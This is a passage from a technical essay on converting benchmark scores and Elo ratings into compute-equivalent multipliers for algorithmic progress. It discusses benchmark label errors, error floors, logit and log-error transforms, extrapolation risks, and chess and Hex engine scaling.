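Between BiT-L and ViT-G/14, accuracy rises by 2.9 points on the original labels and by less than 0.3 on the new ones. With *b* = 0.25 and no floor, those gains convert to multipliers of 2.9 and 1.12. The top two systems also swap ranks.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* took the small differences on ReaL as a sign that ImageNet classification was nearing saturation. The better systems may instead have partly learned the patterns in the original labels, including the mistakes, which can let a system score higher on those labels than one that is always right. Either way, relabelling doesn't reveal the attainable ceiling, because about 9% error remains on the new labels and the scores don't show how much of it comes from flaws in the test.

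SWE-bench Verified asks a system to fix real software problems and runs tests on its solutions. Its errors are of a different kind, because some of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had such tests, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark.

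If nobody could pass those problems, the attainable ceiling would be 83.6%. A new system that cut the error from 25% to 20% would then have a multiplier of about 33, compared with 2.4 if the error floor were zero (again with *b* = 0.25). But a system could score above 83.6%, because a test that rejects one correct solution may accept another. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that has memorized the expected solution can pass even an unfair test. A score above 83.6% may therefore partly reflect memorization.

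FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, needed even more extensive repairs. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored 58% on the original version. The real ceiling was probably higher, since a flawed problem can still have a correct answer key.

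The hardest tier now has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 points. By September 2026, AI systems had between them solved all 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), so the attainable ceiling of the corrected tier appears to be at or very near 100%. That removes one source of inflated multipliers, but a single problem still has a large effect, because going from two wrong answers to one halves the error and gives a multiplier of 16, the same as the earlier step from 2% to 1%.

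### Errors that remain as inference compute grows

Audits look for faults in the questions. Another approach is to follow the same questions as systems get more compute and see which ones they keep getting wrong. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, did this for inference compute with 26 models that answer questions about images. They used four benchmarks and varied both the size of the language model and the resolution of the image. Higher resolution can give the model more visual tokens, the pieces of image information that it processes. Their law for the error rate is

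*L*(*N*, *R*) = *e*∞ + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *R*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters in the language model and *R* is the number of visual tokens. Increasing either one takes more inference compute and shrinks its term in the error. If both grow without limit, the error approaches *e*∞. If only the language model grows, the error can't fall below *e*∞ + *B*/*R*^*β*, so the floor depends on how the old method is allowed to use its extra compute.

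The law accounts for about 90% of the variation in error across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size. Zhao and colleagues then fitted it separately to perception questions, such as reading a sign, and to reasoning questions.

| Fitted floor | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3% | 15.5% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of fits with a floor of at least 20% | 20% | 33% |
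| Share of fits with a floor of at most 1% | 72% | 53% |

The higher mean for reasoning comes from a minority of fits with very high floors. Both medians are 0.1%, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. A floor at that limit is weak evidence that the error would vanish, because a slow power law can look much like a floor over a limited range. For one model family, the median *α* was 0.19, so halving the language-model term would take a model about 38 times as large.

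Results on individual questions give more reason to doubt a fitted error floor near zero. Zhao and colleagues tracked each question through all the tested settings of each model series, which gave 19,890 histories. In 30.7% of them, average accuracy stayed below 20%. Those histories alone account for roughly 25 points of error, averaged over the tested settings. A floor near zero would require nearly all of this error to disappear at scales nobody has tested.

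Another 49.4% of the histories had average accuracy between 20% and 90%. In these, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer rose by 0.239 between the lowest and highest quarters of compute. In the persistently wrong group, it rose by an average of only 0.014, although 32.1% of the group gained more than 0.05 and 27.8% lost more than 0.05.

Persistent errors were more common in reasoning questions (42.2%) than in perception questions (26.5%). The fitted error floor was highest, at 78%, for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images. A question that every model gets wrong may be very hard or may have a wrong answer key, and the models' past results on it can't show which.

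This matters for multipliers because an overall score combines both groups of questions. Suppose two new methods each gain two points, the first on questions that more compute was already fixing and the second on questions that it wasn't. The reference curve gives both methods the same multiplier, even though extra compute could reproduce most of the first method's gain and perhaps none of the second's.

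### When the old method cannot reach the new score

The multiplier is undefined when the old method's floor is at or above the new method's error, but the formula can still return a plausible number. Suppose the error falls from 6% to 5% and the floor is 5.2%. The formula then divides 0.8 by −0.2 and, with *b* = 0.25, raises the result to the fourth power, which gives a meaningless multiplier of 256. Anyone calculating multipliers automatically should check for this case first.

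*Scaling Vision Transformers* reports results for a model trained on 30 million images and then given ten labelled pictures per ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 72.2% after 400,000 training steps but fell to 67.2% after 4 million. Training it longer on the same images would therefore not match a new method that scores 75%. When trained on 3 billion images, the same model reached 76.8% after 400,000 steps and 81.5% after 4 million. So the new method's compute-equivalent multiplier is undefined if the old method has to keep its training set, but finite if it can use more data.

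When the multiplier is undefined, an author can still report a lower bound. If the old method was trained with 50 times the new method's compute and still scored clearly lower, the multiplier is more than 50, provided smaller runs of the old method didn't do better. Like the bound from the 2011 CIFAR-10 system, this one doesn't depend on a fitted floor. It requires a fair attempt to get the best out of the old method, and a gap too large for sampling noise to explain.

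A lower bound on the multiplier gives only a lower bound on the algorithmic share. If compute grew a thousandfold over the same period, a multiplier of more than 50 means the share is at least 36%. The training run doesn't support the 100% that an infinite multiplier would give.

Undefined multipliers also make averages unreliable. Leaving them out removes the cases where the old method did worst, so the average comes out too low. Replacing them with a large number makes the average depend on the number the author picked. A median avoids both problems as long as fewer than half the multipliers are undefined, because the undefined ones can go at the top of the sorted list.

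## Error-rate and logit transforms

Because accuracy stops at 100%, researchers often convert it to a scale with no maximum before comparing systems, usually the logarithm of the error rate or the logarithm of the odds of success. Neither conversion changes the multiplier if somebody has run the old method up to the new score, but the choice of scale matters when part of the reference curve is a guess.

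### How the transforms work

If *p* is accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, the error rate is 1 − *p*. The log-error transform replaces *p* with ln(1 − *p*). Flipping the sign gives the negative log error, −ln(1 − *p*), which rises with accuracy. Halving the error rate always adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the negative log error. In base-10 logarithms, the negative log error counts the nines in the accuracy: 90% is 1, 99% is 2 and 99.9% is 3.

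The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*)

The logit of *p* is the negative log error, −ln(1 − *p*), plus ln *p*. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is close to zero, so the two scales are nearly the same.

| Accuracy | Negative log error | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.20 |
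| 99% | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 6.91 |

A multiplier depends more on the change in the transformed score than on the transformed score itself. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy adds 0.69 to the negative log error and 0.70 to the logit. Going from 50% to 75% also halves the error, so it adds the same 0.69 to the negative log error, but it adds 1.10 to the logit. A small gain at accuracy *p* raises the logit 1/*p* times as much as it raises the negative log error, which is twice as much at 50% accuracy and ten times as much at 10%.

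Neither scale allows for guessing or for faults in the test. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that knows nothing scores about 25%, and errors in the answer key can put the attainable ceiling below 100%. The rescaled logit handles both problems by replacing 0 and 1 with the guessing level *g* and the attainable ceiling *u*:

ln((*p* − *g*) / (*u* − *p*))

With *u* = 1, the rescaled logit is the ordinary logit of a score corrected for guessing, (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use this version for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses item response theory, which models a test score as the result of a system's ability and the test's difficulty. Solving the model's equation for ability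 gives the same logit, multiplied by one constant and added to another.

The guessing level is fairly easy to find. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by averaging the scores of ten very small models. The ceiling is much harder to find, and it affects high scores more than the guessing level does. With *g* at 25%, going from 90% to 95% adds 0.77 to the rescaled logit if the ceiling is 100%, and 1.87 if it is 96%. If a score is above the assumed ceiling, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is a clear sign that the assumption was wrong.

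### Scores of exactly 0% or 100%

At 100%, both the logit and the negative log error are infinite. At 0%, the logit is minus infinity and the negative log error is zero. To keep the values finite, analysts usually move extreme scores slightly inward. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, clips scores slightly away from the endpoints. *ProactBench* (2026) adds half a success and half a failure, so *k* correct answers out of *n* give a logit of ln((*k* + 0.5)/(*n* − *k* + 0.5)).

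*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking in each task, compresses the whole score range from 0–1 to 0.001–0.999, which keeps the logit within about ±6.9. Using any margin between 0.0001 and 0.01 left the rankings and ability estimates essentially unchanged.

That is reassuring for a ranking based on many scores between the minimum and maximum, but not for a multiplier calculated from one perfect score. Suppose the old method's logit rises by 0.44 for each tenfold increase in compute. A perfect score has a logit of 4.6 with a margin of 0.01 and 9.2 with a margin of 0.0001. That difference changes the multiplier by a factor of about 30 billion, entirely because of the choice of margin, a constant used to avoid dividing by zero.

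If a system answers all *n* independent questions correctly, its true error rate could still be above zero, so it is safer to use an upper limit. The 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 questions. For a set of 43, like the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it is 6.7%. The compute that the old method needs to reach 93.3% accuracy then gives a lower bound on the multiplier.

### A measured multiplier is the same on every scale

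Let *s*(*C*) be the old method's score with compute *C*, and let *T* be any strictly increasing transform, such as the logit. The new method scores *p* with compute *C*(new). The old method matches it at the compute *C*(old) where

*s*(*C*(old)) = *p*

Now transform both scores:

*T*(*s*(*C*(old))) = *T*(*p*)

A strictly increasing transform never gives two different scores the same value, so the second equation holds exactly when the first does. The curves therefore meet at the same compute, and *C*(old)/*C*(new) doesn't change.

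The transform stretches the graph's vertical axis, but the multiplier is a horizontal distance, so even a very crude transform leaves it unchanged. For example, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* includes an option that replaces each score with its rank among the models tested. This discards the size of the gaps between scores, but two methods with equal scores still have equal ranks.

If the old method actually needs 1,000 times as much compute as the new one to reach 99% accuracy, the multiplier is 1,000 whether the score is expressed as accuracy, logits or number of nines. Changing the scale doesn't reduce the multiplier's uncertainty from sampling noise either, because the ends of a confidence interval for the score convert to the same two compute values on every scale. If the old method's error floor keeps it from reaching the new score, no scale gives a finite multiplier.

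The proof needs a measurement of the old method at the new method's score, but often there are only measurements on either side of it. Suppose the old method scores 60% with 1 unit of compute and 70% with 10, and the new method scores 65% with 1 unit. Drawing a straight line between the old method's two points, with compute on a log scale, gives a multiplier of 3.2 in raw accuracy, 3.0 in logits and 2.9 in log error. As long as the old method's score rises steadily with compute, the multiplier must lie between 1 and 10, which limits the error from the choice of scale.

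The choice of transform can greatly affect extrapolations past the last measurement, averages of several scores, and the split of a gain between algorithms and compute.

### Extrapolating past the last measurement

In this example, the old method again scores 60% with 1 unit of compute and 70% with 10, and nobody has trained it with more. For each scale, the table extends a straight line through these two points, plotted against the logarithm of compute.

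| Target accuracy | Raw accuracy | Logit | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32 units | 37 units | 43 units |
| 90% | 1,000 | about 11,400 | about 66,000 |
| 99% | about 8,000 | about 3 billion | about 7 trillion |

All three scales fit the two measurements perfectly and roughly agree at 75%, but at 99% they differ by a factor of almost a billion.

The line in raw accuracy passes 100% at 10,000 units. The transforms remove such impossible predictions, but here they also enlarge the multiplier. Switching to logits raises an already suspicious multiplier of 1,000 to 11,400.

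Logit and log error nearly coincide near 100%, but the two lines give very different compute estimates there. Both lines take their slope from the middle of the scale, where a step from 60% to 70% is larger in logits than in log error. Near 100%, a straight line in either scale is approximately a power law in the error rate. The slope of the logit line implies that halving the error takes 37 times the compute, while the slope of the log-error line implies 257 times. Each further halving multiplies the ratio between the two estimates by about seven.

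The logit and log-error transforms mostly agree when the measurements are already near the maximum. Suppose the old method scores 95% with 1 unit of compute and 97% with 10. To reach 99%, it needs about 1,270 units according to the logit, 1,410 according to the log error, and only 100 according to raw accuracy. In this range, using either transform instead of raw accuracy changes the estimate much more than switching between the two transforms.

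A transform can shrink the multiplier as well as enlarge it. If the old method scores 10% with 1 unit of compute and 20% with 10, extrapolating to 30% gives 100 units on the raw scale, 136 in log error and 46 in logits. The logit figure is lower because, below 50%, a straight line in logits curves upward in raw accuracy.

The guessing level and ceiling also affect the extrapolation. In the 60% and 70% example, the ordinary logit gives 11,400 units for 90% accuracy. A guessing level of 25% lowers this estimate to about 5,300. Adding a ceiling of 96% raises the estimate to about 15,000, and the old method then never reaches 99%.

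### Averaging scores before or after the transform

Suppose a test has two items and two methods attempt each item many times. One method gets the first item right 99% of the time and the second 69% of the time. The other gets each item right 84% of the time. Both methods have a mean score of 84%.

In logits, the first method's item scores are 4.60 and 0.80. Their average is 2.70, which converts back to an accuracy of about 94%. The second method's average is still 84%. At a slope of 0.44 logits per tenfold increase in compute, the second method would need more than 200 times the compute to match the first, although their raw means are equal.

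This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about transforming a single final score. Averaging before the transform gives a different final score from averaging after it, so the two are different metrics.

Averaging in logits makes the average very sensitive to items near the ceiling. If the first method improves from 99% to 99.9% on its easy item, its raw mean rises by less than half a point, but its logit average rises from about 94% to 98%. A single item at exactly 100% makes the average infinite. Scores near zero pull the logit average down in the same way. Item scores of 1% and 31% have a raw mean of 16% but a logit average of about 6%. Averaging log error gives about 17% for that pair and about 94% for 99% and 69%, so it gives extra weight only to high scores.

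The raw mean is the right average for someone who will use the system on items drawn at random, because it is the fraction of answers that will be correct. Averaging in logits makes more sense when each score is a separate test of the same underlying ability. But sampling noise in logits is larger near the ceiling. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.065 at 60% accuracy and 0.32 at 99%. An average or fitted line that weights all logits equally therefore gives the noisiest scores too much influence.

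### Arguments for each scale

Raw accuracy is a sensible measure if every correct answer is worth the same amount, because a system's value is then proportional to its accuracy and the last point is worth no more than any other. Raw accuracy is also a reasonable approximation of capability in the middle of the scale. Ho and colleagues start by assuming that accuracy rises roughly in line with capability unless a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and use an S-shaped curve to smooth the two ends.

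Log error suits people who care about how rarely a system fails. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code at fixed intervals and wants it to be right as often as possible. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate. Because the first engineer's measure can't exceed 100%, models trained on very different budgets eventually look alike to that engineer, while the second keeps seeing a difference.

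For example, suppose the error rate is 40% at 1 unit of compute and falls as compute to the power −1/8. A low-compute model with 10⁴ units has an error of 12.6%, and a high-compute model with 10⁸ units has an error of 4%. Later, the low-compute model has 10⁸ units and the high-compute model has 10¹⁶, so their errors are 4% and 0.4%. The gap in accuracy has narrowed from 8.6 points to 3.6, while the ratio of the errors has widened from about 3 to 10. Both descriptions are correct, and on either scale the low-compute model needed 10,000 times as much compute to catch up at first and 100 million times as much later.

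Fogelson and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect log error to be straight near the top. A language model produces an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *L* be the model's average loss per token above its floor, so that the probability of getting a token right is about *e*^(−*L*). If an answer has *T* tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, accuracy is

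*p* = *e*^(−*LT*)

Loss falls roughly as a power of compute, *L* = *A* · *C*^(−*α*). Substituting this gives

*p* = exp(−*A* · *T* · *C*^(−*α*))

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-shaped curve called a Gompertz function. When *LT* is small, the error rate 1 − *p* is approximately *LT*, and so

−ln(1 − *p*) ≈ *α* ln *C* − ln(*AT*)

The right-hand side is linear in log compute. Fogelson and colleagues use a published scaling law for language models to estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute.

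The approximation fails in the middle of the scale, where *LT* isn't small. The quantity −ln(−ln *p*) stays straight across the whole scale. It differs from both the logit and the log error at moderate accuracy and converges with them near 100%. In the 60% and 70% example, it gives 40 units for 75% accuracy, about 25,000 for 90% and about 86 billion for 99%. All three figures lie between those from the logit and the log error.

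The derivation is only a rough guide, because it treats token errors as independent and gives every question the same length and difficulty. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and allowing for this can lead to the logit instead. Suppose that a system answers a question correctly whenever its ability exceeds the question's difficulty, and that ability rises in proportion to log compute. The accuracy curve then traces the cumulative distribution of difficulties. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve with heavier tails, the logit of accuracy is exactly straight against log compute. A large number of very hard questions would bend that line, so no single transform is likely to be right for every test. Krajewski and colleagues make the related point that a benchmark's overall trend depends heavily on which questions are in it.

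### Which scale is straight in practice

Early evidence favoured an S-shaped curve. Owen (2024) fitted logistic curves relating compute to language models' scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of test questions. Fogelson and colleagues cite this result and a later study that found a similar relationship between logits and log compute. These fits show that accuracy curves bend at both ends, as they must for any score with a minimum and a maximum, but they are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the upper bend.

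The largest recent test used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the 98th percentile of accuracy at each level of pre-training compute (the compute for a model's main training run, before any fine-tuning). They did this for six benchmarks, using the curve

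*p* = *y*₀ + *L* · σ(*a* + *βz*)

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ is the logistic function, and *L* is the height of the curve rather than a loss. Rearranging the equation shows that the rescaled logit is a straight line in *z*, with limits *g* = *y*₀ and *u* = *y*₀ + *L*, both estimated in the fit.

Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. Ideally, 98% of the newer models would score at or below the curve. The table gives the average difference between the actual percentage and 98%.

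| Curve | Average miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 3.6 |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 2.2 |

The sigmoid did slightly better than a much more flexible curve, but the comparison didn't include a straight line in log error or a Gompertz curve. It also provides little evidence about extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues tested only within the range of compute that both periods shared. Most of the evidence comes from scores well below the ceiling. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundaries ranged from 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

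The boundary follows the best models at each level of compute, however their developers trained them, so it also isn't the reference curve of any one method. It kept rising from one period to the next on the hardest mathematics problems. A multiplier measured against it would depend on the date of the curve.

Mertens and colleagues provide a direct example of a multiplier calculated in logits. They regressed the guess-corrected logit of MMLU-Pro on log compute for 809 language models, allowing for each model's developer and release period. Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the logit. If better methods add *δ* to the logit at the same compute, the multiplier is

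*m* = 10^(*δ*/0.79)

Models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored 0.69 higher than those from the first year of the sample, which gives a multiplier of 7.5.

The formula gives the same multiplier at every score because it assumes that the logit has the same slope everywhere. Other results from Mertens and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption. Among the major developers, the slope was 1.10 for the half of the models with the least compute and 0.47 for the other half. A logit gain of 0.69 corresponds to a multiplier of 4.3 with the first slope and 30 with the second. Each estimate rests on only 61 models, and the two groups have different mixes of developers, so the difference doesn't prove that the curve bends. Mertens and colleagues also tried two asymmetric versions of the logit and found very similar results overall, but they note that their data weren't rich enough to estimate the curve's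 whole shape at once.

Krajewski and colleagues had more control because they trained their own models, of up to 17 billion parameters, using the same recipe. After correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing, they found that −ln *p* falls as a power of compute on twelve benchmarks. This is the same Gompertz curve that Fogelson and colleagues derive from token errors, but Krajewski and colleagues found it by looking for a simple formula that fitted the data.

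They also tested extrapolation by fitting the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicting the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible formula, though the flexible one was better on six of the twelve benchmarks. An error of two points is very good for a forecast of accuracy, but it may not be for a multiplier. With the slope from the 60% and 70% example, a two-point error changes the implied compute by a factor of about 1.7 at 70% accuracy and 4.5 at 90%. A multiplier in the thousands also requires extrapolating hundreds of times further than 6.7-fold.

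The main version of their law assumes that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does not assume this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It fits a sigmoid in log compute with an estimated upper limit, and leaves out the earliest part of training to make the fits more stable. The law that Nezhurina and colleagues used for image classifiers also has an estimated error floor, and its log error follows a straight line only when error is well above that floor and well below chance level. No transform with a fixed ceiling of 100% will straighten the curve of a method that has its own error floor.

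## Win rates and Elo ratings

A win rate is a bounded metric, and game researchers usually remove the bound by converting it to an Elo rating, which is a logit in different units. A player's expected score is its average number of points per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If one player's expected score against another is *p*, its rating is higher by

*D* = 400 log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

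This is about 174 times the logit of *p*. Each 400-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the odds by ten.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes an equivalent scale, on which each player has a strength and the odds in a match are the ratio of the two players' strengths. A player's rating is proportional to the logarithm of its strength, so if a program's rating rises in a straight line against log compute, its strength grows as a power of compute. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) gives an exponent of roughly 1.3 for the board game Hex, or 520 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 500 in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best ratings also followed a straight line until the programs played optimally.

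### One opponent or a chain of opponents

Suppose each program in a series beats the one before it by 10 to 1.

| Rating above the weakest program | Expected score against the weakest | Expected score against the previous program |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 90.9% |

A program's expected score against a single fixed opponent soon gets so close to 100% that further progress is hard to see. If each new program plays the previous one instead, its expected score stays at 90.9%, and adding up the rating gaps between successive programs gives a rating that keeps rising.

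A chain of intermediate opponents also measures the gap more precisely with the same number of games. In 3,000 games between programs 1,200 rating points apart, the weaker one scores the equivalent of only about three wins, so the standard error of the gap is roughly 100 rating points. Dividing the 3,000 games equally among three links of 400 points each reduces the standard error of the whole gap to about 33 points.

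*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) gives an example of this problem. Rebel 6, an old engine (chess-playing program) from a series that won a world computer championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest modern engines. Taken literally, this implies an infinite rating gap. By the 3/*n* rule for perfect scores, Rebel's expected score is at most about 0.3%, so the gap is at least about 1,000 points. Hippke estimated that collecting ten draws could take 15 days on one processor core.

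Chains of comparisons assume that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A will beat C by the amount the ratings predict. This can fail, as in rock-paper-scissors, where three programs that always play rock, always play paper and always play scissors have equal ratings, yet the paper program beats the rock program in every game. Converting that win rate into compute would give an infinite multiplier between two equally rated programs.

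*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* tested whether this affected its Hex results. Its main ratings came from 2,800 saved versions of its programs, with 1,024 games between each pair, and gave a slope of 510 points per tenfold increase in compute. Playing each version 64,000 times against a single top program instead gave a slope of 600, with noisier results. On the largest board, random play was about 2,000 points below perfect play, or odds of 100,000 to 1, so even 64,000 games were too few to measure the weakest players reliably.

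### Converting a win rate into compute

Let *s* be the number of rating points the old program gains from ten times as much compute. If the new program has an expected score of *p* against it when both use the same compute, the multiplier is

*m* = 10^(*D*/*s*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(400/*s*)

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated a slope of 242 for chess in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. The table compares this with the slope of 500 for Hex.

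| Expected score | Rating gap | Multiplier, *s* = 242 | Multiplier, *s* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 191 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 382 | 38 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 798 | about 2,000 | 39 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | about 91,000 | 251 |

With the chess slope, going from 99% to 99.9% makes the multiplier about 46 times as large.

These multipliers are right only if *s* is the slope for the old program with nothing changed except its compute. The slope must also stay constant all the way up to the new program's level, which for a 99.9% score means almost five tenfold increases in compute. The multiplier is very sensitive to the slope, and halving *s* squares it. At 121 points per tenfold increase, a 90% score would give a multiplier of about 1,400 instead of 38. If the new program had more compute than the old one in the match, the calculation also requires dividing the multiplier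 by the ratio of the new program's compute to the old one's.

In one simple game, the slope is constant at every level. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, and in general the odds equal the ratio of compute. The slope is therefore exactly 400, and a 99.9% win rate corresponds to a multiplier of 999. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* compares Hex to this game because a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute also wins about two-thirds of the time. But the paper says the resemblance may be a coincidence, and the number-drawing game has no limit of perfect play.

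### Where the chess slope comes from

Thompson, Ge and Manso collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They rated the programs up to 2006 from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where computers play each other. They fitted a straight line relating 31 programs' ratings to the logarithm of the number of positions each examined per second. Ratings rose by 242 points for each tenfold increase in speed, with a standard error of 16. The slope's 95% confidence interval alone gives a range of about 25,000 to 490,000 for the multiplier at a 99.9% score.

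For Go, they used 104 programs since 1990 and measured compute in arithmetic operations per second. The slope was 246, with a standard error of 24. The close agreement with chess may be partly coincidental, because the Go ratings came from converting players' ranks and handicaps to a European rating scale, so a 400-point difference may not correspond to the ten-to-one odds in the formula above.

Neither line follows a fixed program. Newer programs generally had faster computers and better software, so the slope includes some of the gain from software. Suppose that a fixed program gains *s* points per tenfold increase in compute, that better software adds *a* points a year, and that compute grows by a factor of 10^*g* a year. Across successive programs, the slope is then

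*s* + *a*/*g*

In the chess data, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and *g* was 0.14. If *s* is 200, compute contributed 28 of those points and software 9.6. If *s* is 100, compute contributed 14 and software 23.6. Both cases give the same slope across programs, about 269, which is close to the fitted 242. But a 90% score converts to a multiplier of about 81 if *s* is 200 and 6,600 if *s* is 100. If software improved along with compute, using the slope across programs makes the multiplier too small.

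The way compute is measured adds to the problem. A faster method of evaluating positions raises the number examined per second without new hardware. A program such as AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search, examines fewer positions but does more computation on each one.

Thompson, Ge and Manso tried to reduce the effect of shared trends by comparing changes in rating with changes in compute. The Go slope fell only to 209, but the chess slope fell to 93, with a standard error of 55. At that slope, a 90% score converts to a multiplier of about 13,000. They call this a stricter test because it requires extra compute to help immediately, and programmers may need time to exploit new hardware. Errors in the compute figures would also lower the slope. IBM's team had planned on about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed for Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry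 Kasparov in 1997, so the original chess slope of 242 isn't implausible for that period.

### Draws near perfect play

Chess has a second ceiling, which a longer chain of opponents can't remove. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. As two programs approach perfect play, more of their games are drawn, the expected score moves towards 50% and the rating gap shrinks.

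Suppose a new engine wins ten games for each one it loses. The expected score still depends on how many other games are drawn.

| Games drawn | Expected score | Rating gap | Multiplier, *s* = 242 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 400 | 45 |
| 50% | 70.5% | 151 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 54.1% | 28 | 1.3 |
| 98% | 50.8% | 6 | 1.06 |

The last column keeps the slope at 242, which makes better methods seem to hardly matter near perfect play. But draws also reduce how much the old engine gains from extra compute, and if the slope falls along with the gap, the multiplier needn't shrink. At 14 points per doubling of compute, for example, a gap of 28 points is worth a factor of 4.

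The lead that any opponent can gain over a very strong engine is also limited. If the old engine makes a losing mistake in 2% of its games and draws the rest, even a perfect opponent scores only 51%, which is a lead of 7 Elo points. No method could then show a 50-point improvement in a direct match.

Hex can't end in a draw, but it has a similar limit. A perfect player who moves first always wins. In the Hex experiments, each pair of programs took turns going first, so two perfect players would each win half the games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* set the rating of perfect play to zero, so zero is the highest possible rating on its scale.

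### What a doubling of thinking time buys

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) measured the slope for a fixed engine. Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half as much thinking time, then that copy played another with half of its own time, and so on for twelve halvings. The top rating, 3,302, came from a public list based on the engine's games against many others. This table groups the results into sets of four doublings.

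| Positions examined per move | Rating gain | Points per tenfold increase | Multiplier for a 90% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 | 747 | 3.2 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 | 335 | 14 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 | 81 | about 55,000 |

The last column uses each group's average slope to convert a 90% score into a compute multiplier. No single slope fits even this one engine, because the average across the whole range is 387 points per tenfold increase, well above 242, while the slope at the top is only a third of 242.

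Individual steps are less reliable than the overall pattern. The first doubling added 335 points and the last added 14. The matches at the top of the range had only 100 games each, so the standard error for one step could be as much as 35 points, though less if many games were drawn. The top four doublings together added 97 points, with a standard error of at most about 70. Even allowing for that error, their gain is far below the 403 points added by the four before them.

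The flattening isn't due only to perfect play, since by 2020 Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8. The compute Stockfish 8 would have needed to make up those 150 points depends on the gain per doubling. At 70 points per doubling, a common rule of thumb among chess programmers, it would have needed 4.4 times as much. At 35 points, the measured gain between 1.1 million and 2.2 million positions per move, it would have needed about 20 times as much, and at 14 points, the gain at the last measured step, about 1,700 times as much.

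Houdini 3, another strong engine, gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI trends, also found diminishing gains from faster hardware in Go.

These tests cover only fairly short thinking times by current standards. The old processor behind the public rating took 22.5 seconds to examine 17.5 million positions, while a fast desktop chip from 2021 takes about a quarter of a second. Hippke therefore didn't measure the gain from doubling a long thinking time on such a chip. He also doesn't report how many games were drawn, so we can't tell how much of the flattening comes from draws.

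### Old engines on new computers, and the reverse

The most reliable way to get a multiplier, which requires no slope or rating scale, is to give the old engine more time until it scores evenly against the new one. Hippke used this method on Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The engines swapped colours, played at least 100 games at each setting and used no opening books or endgame tables. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35 times.

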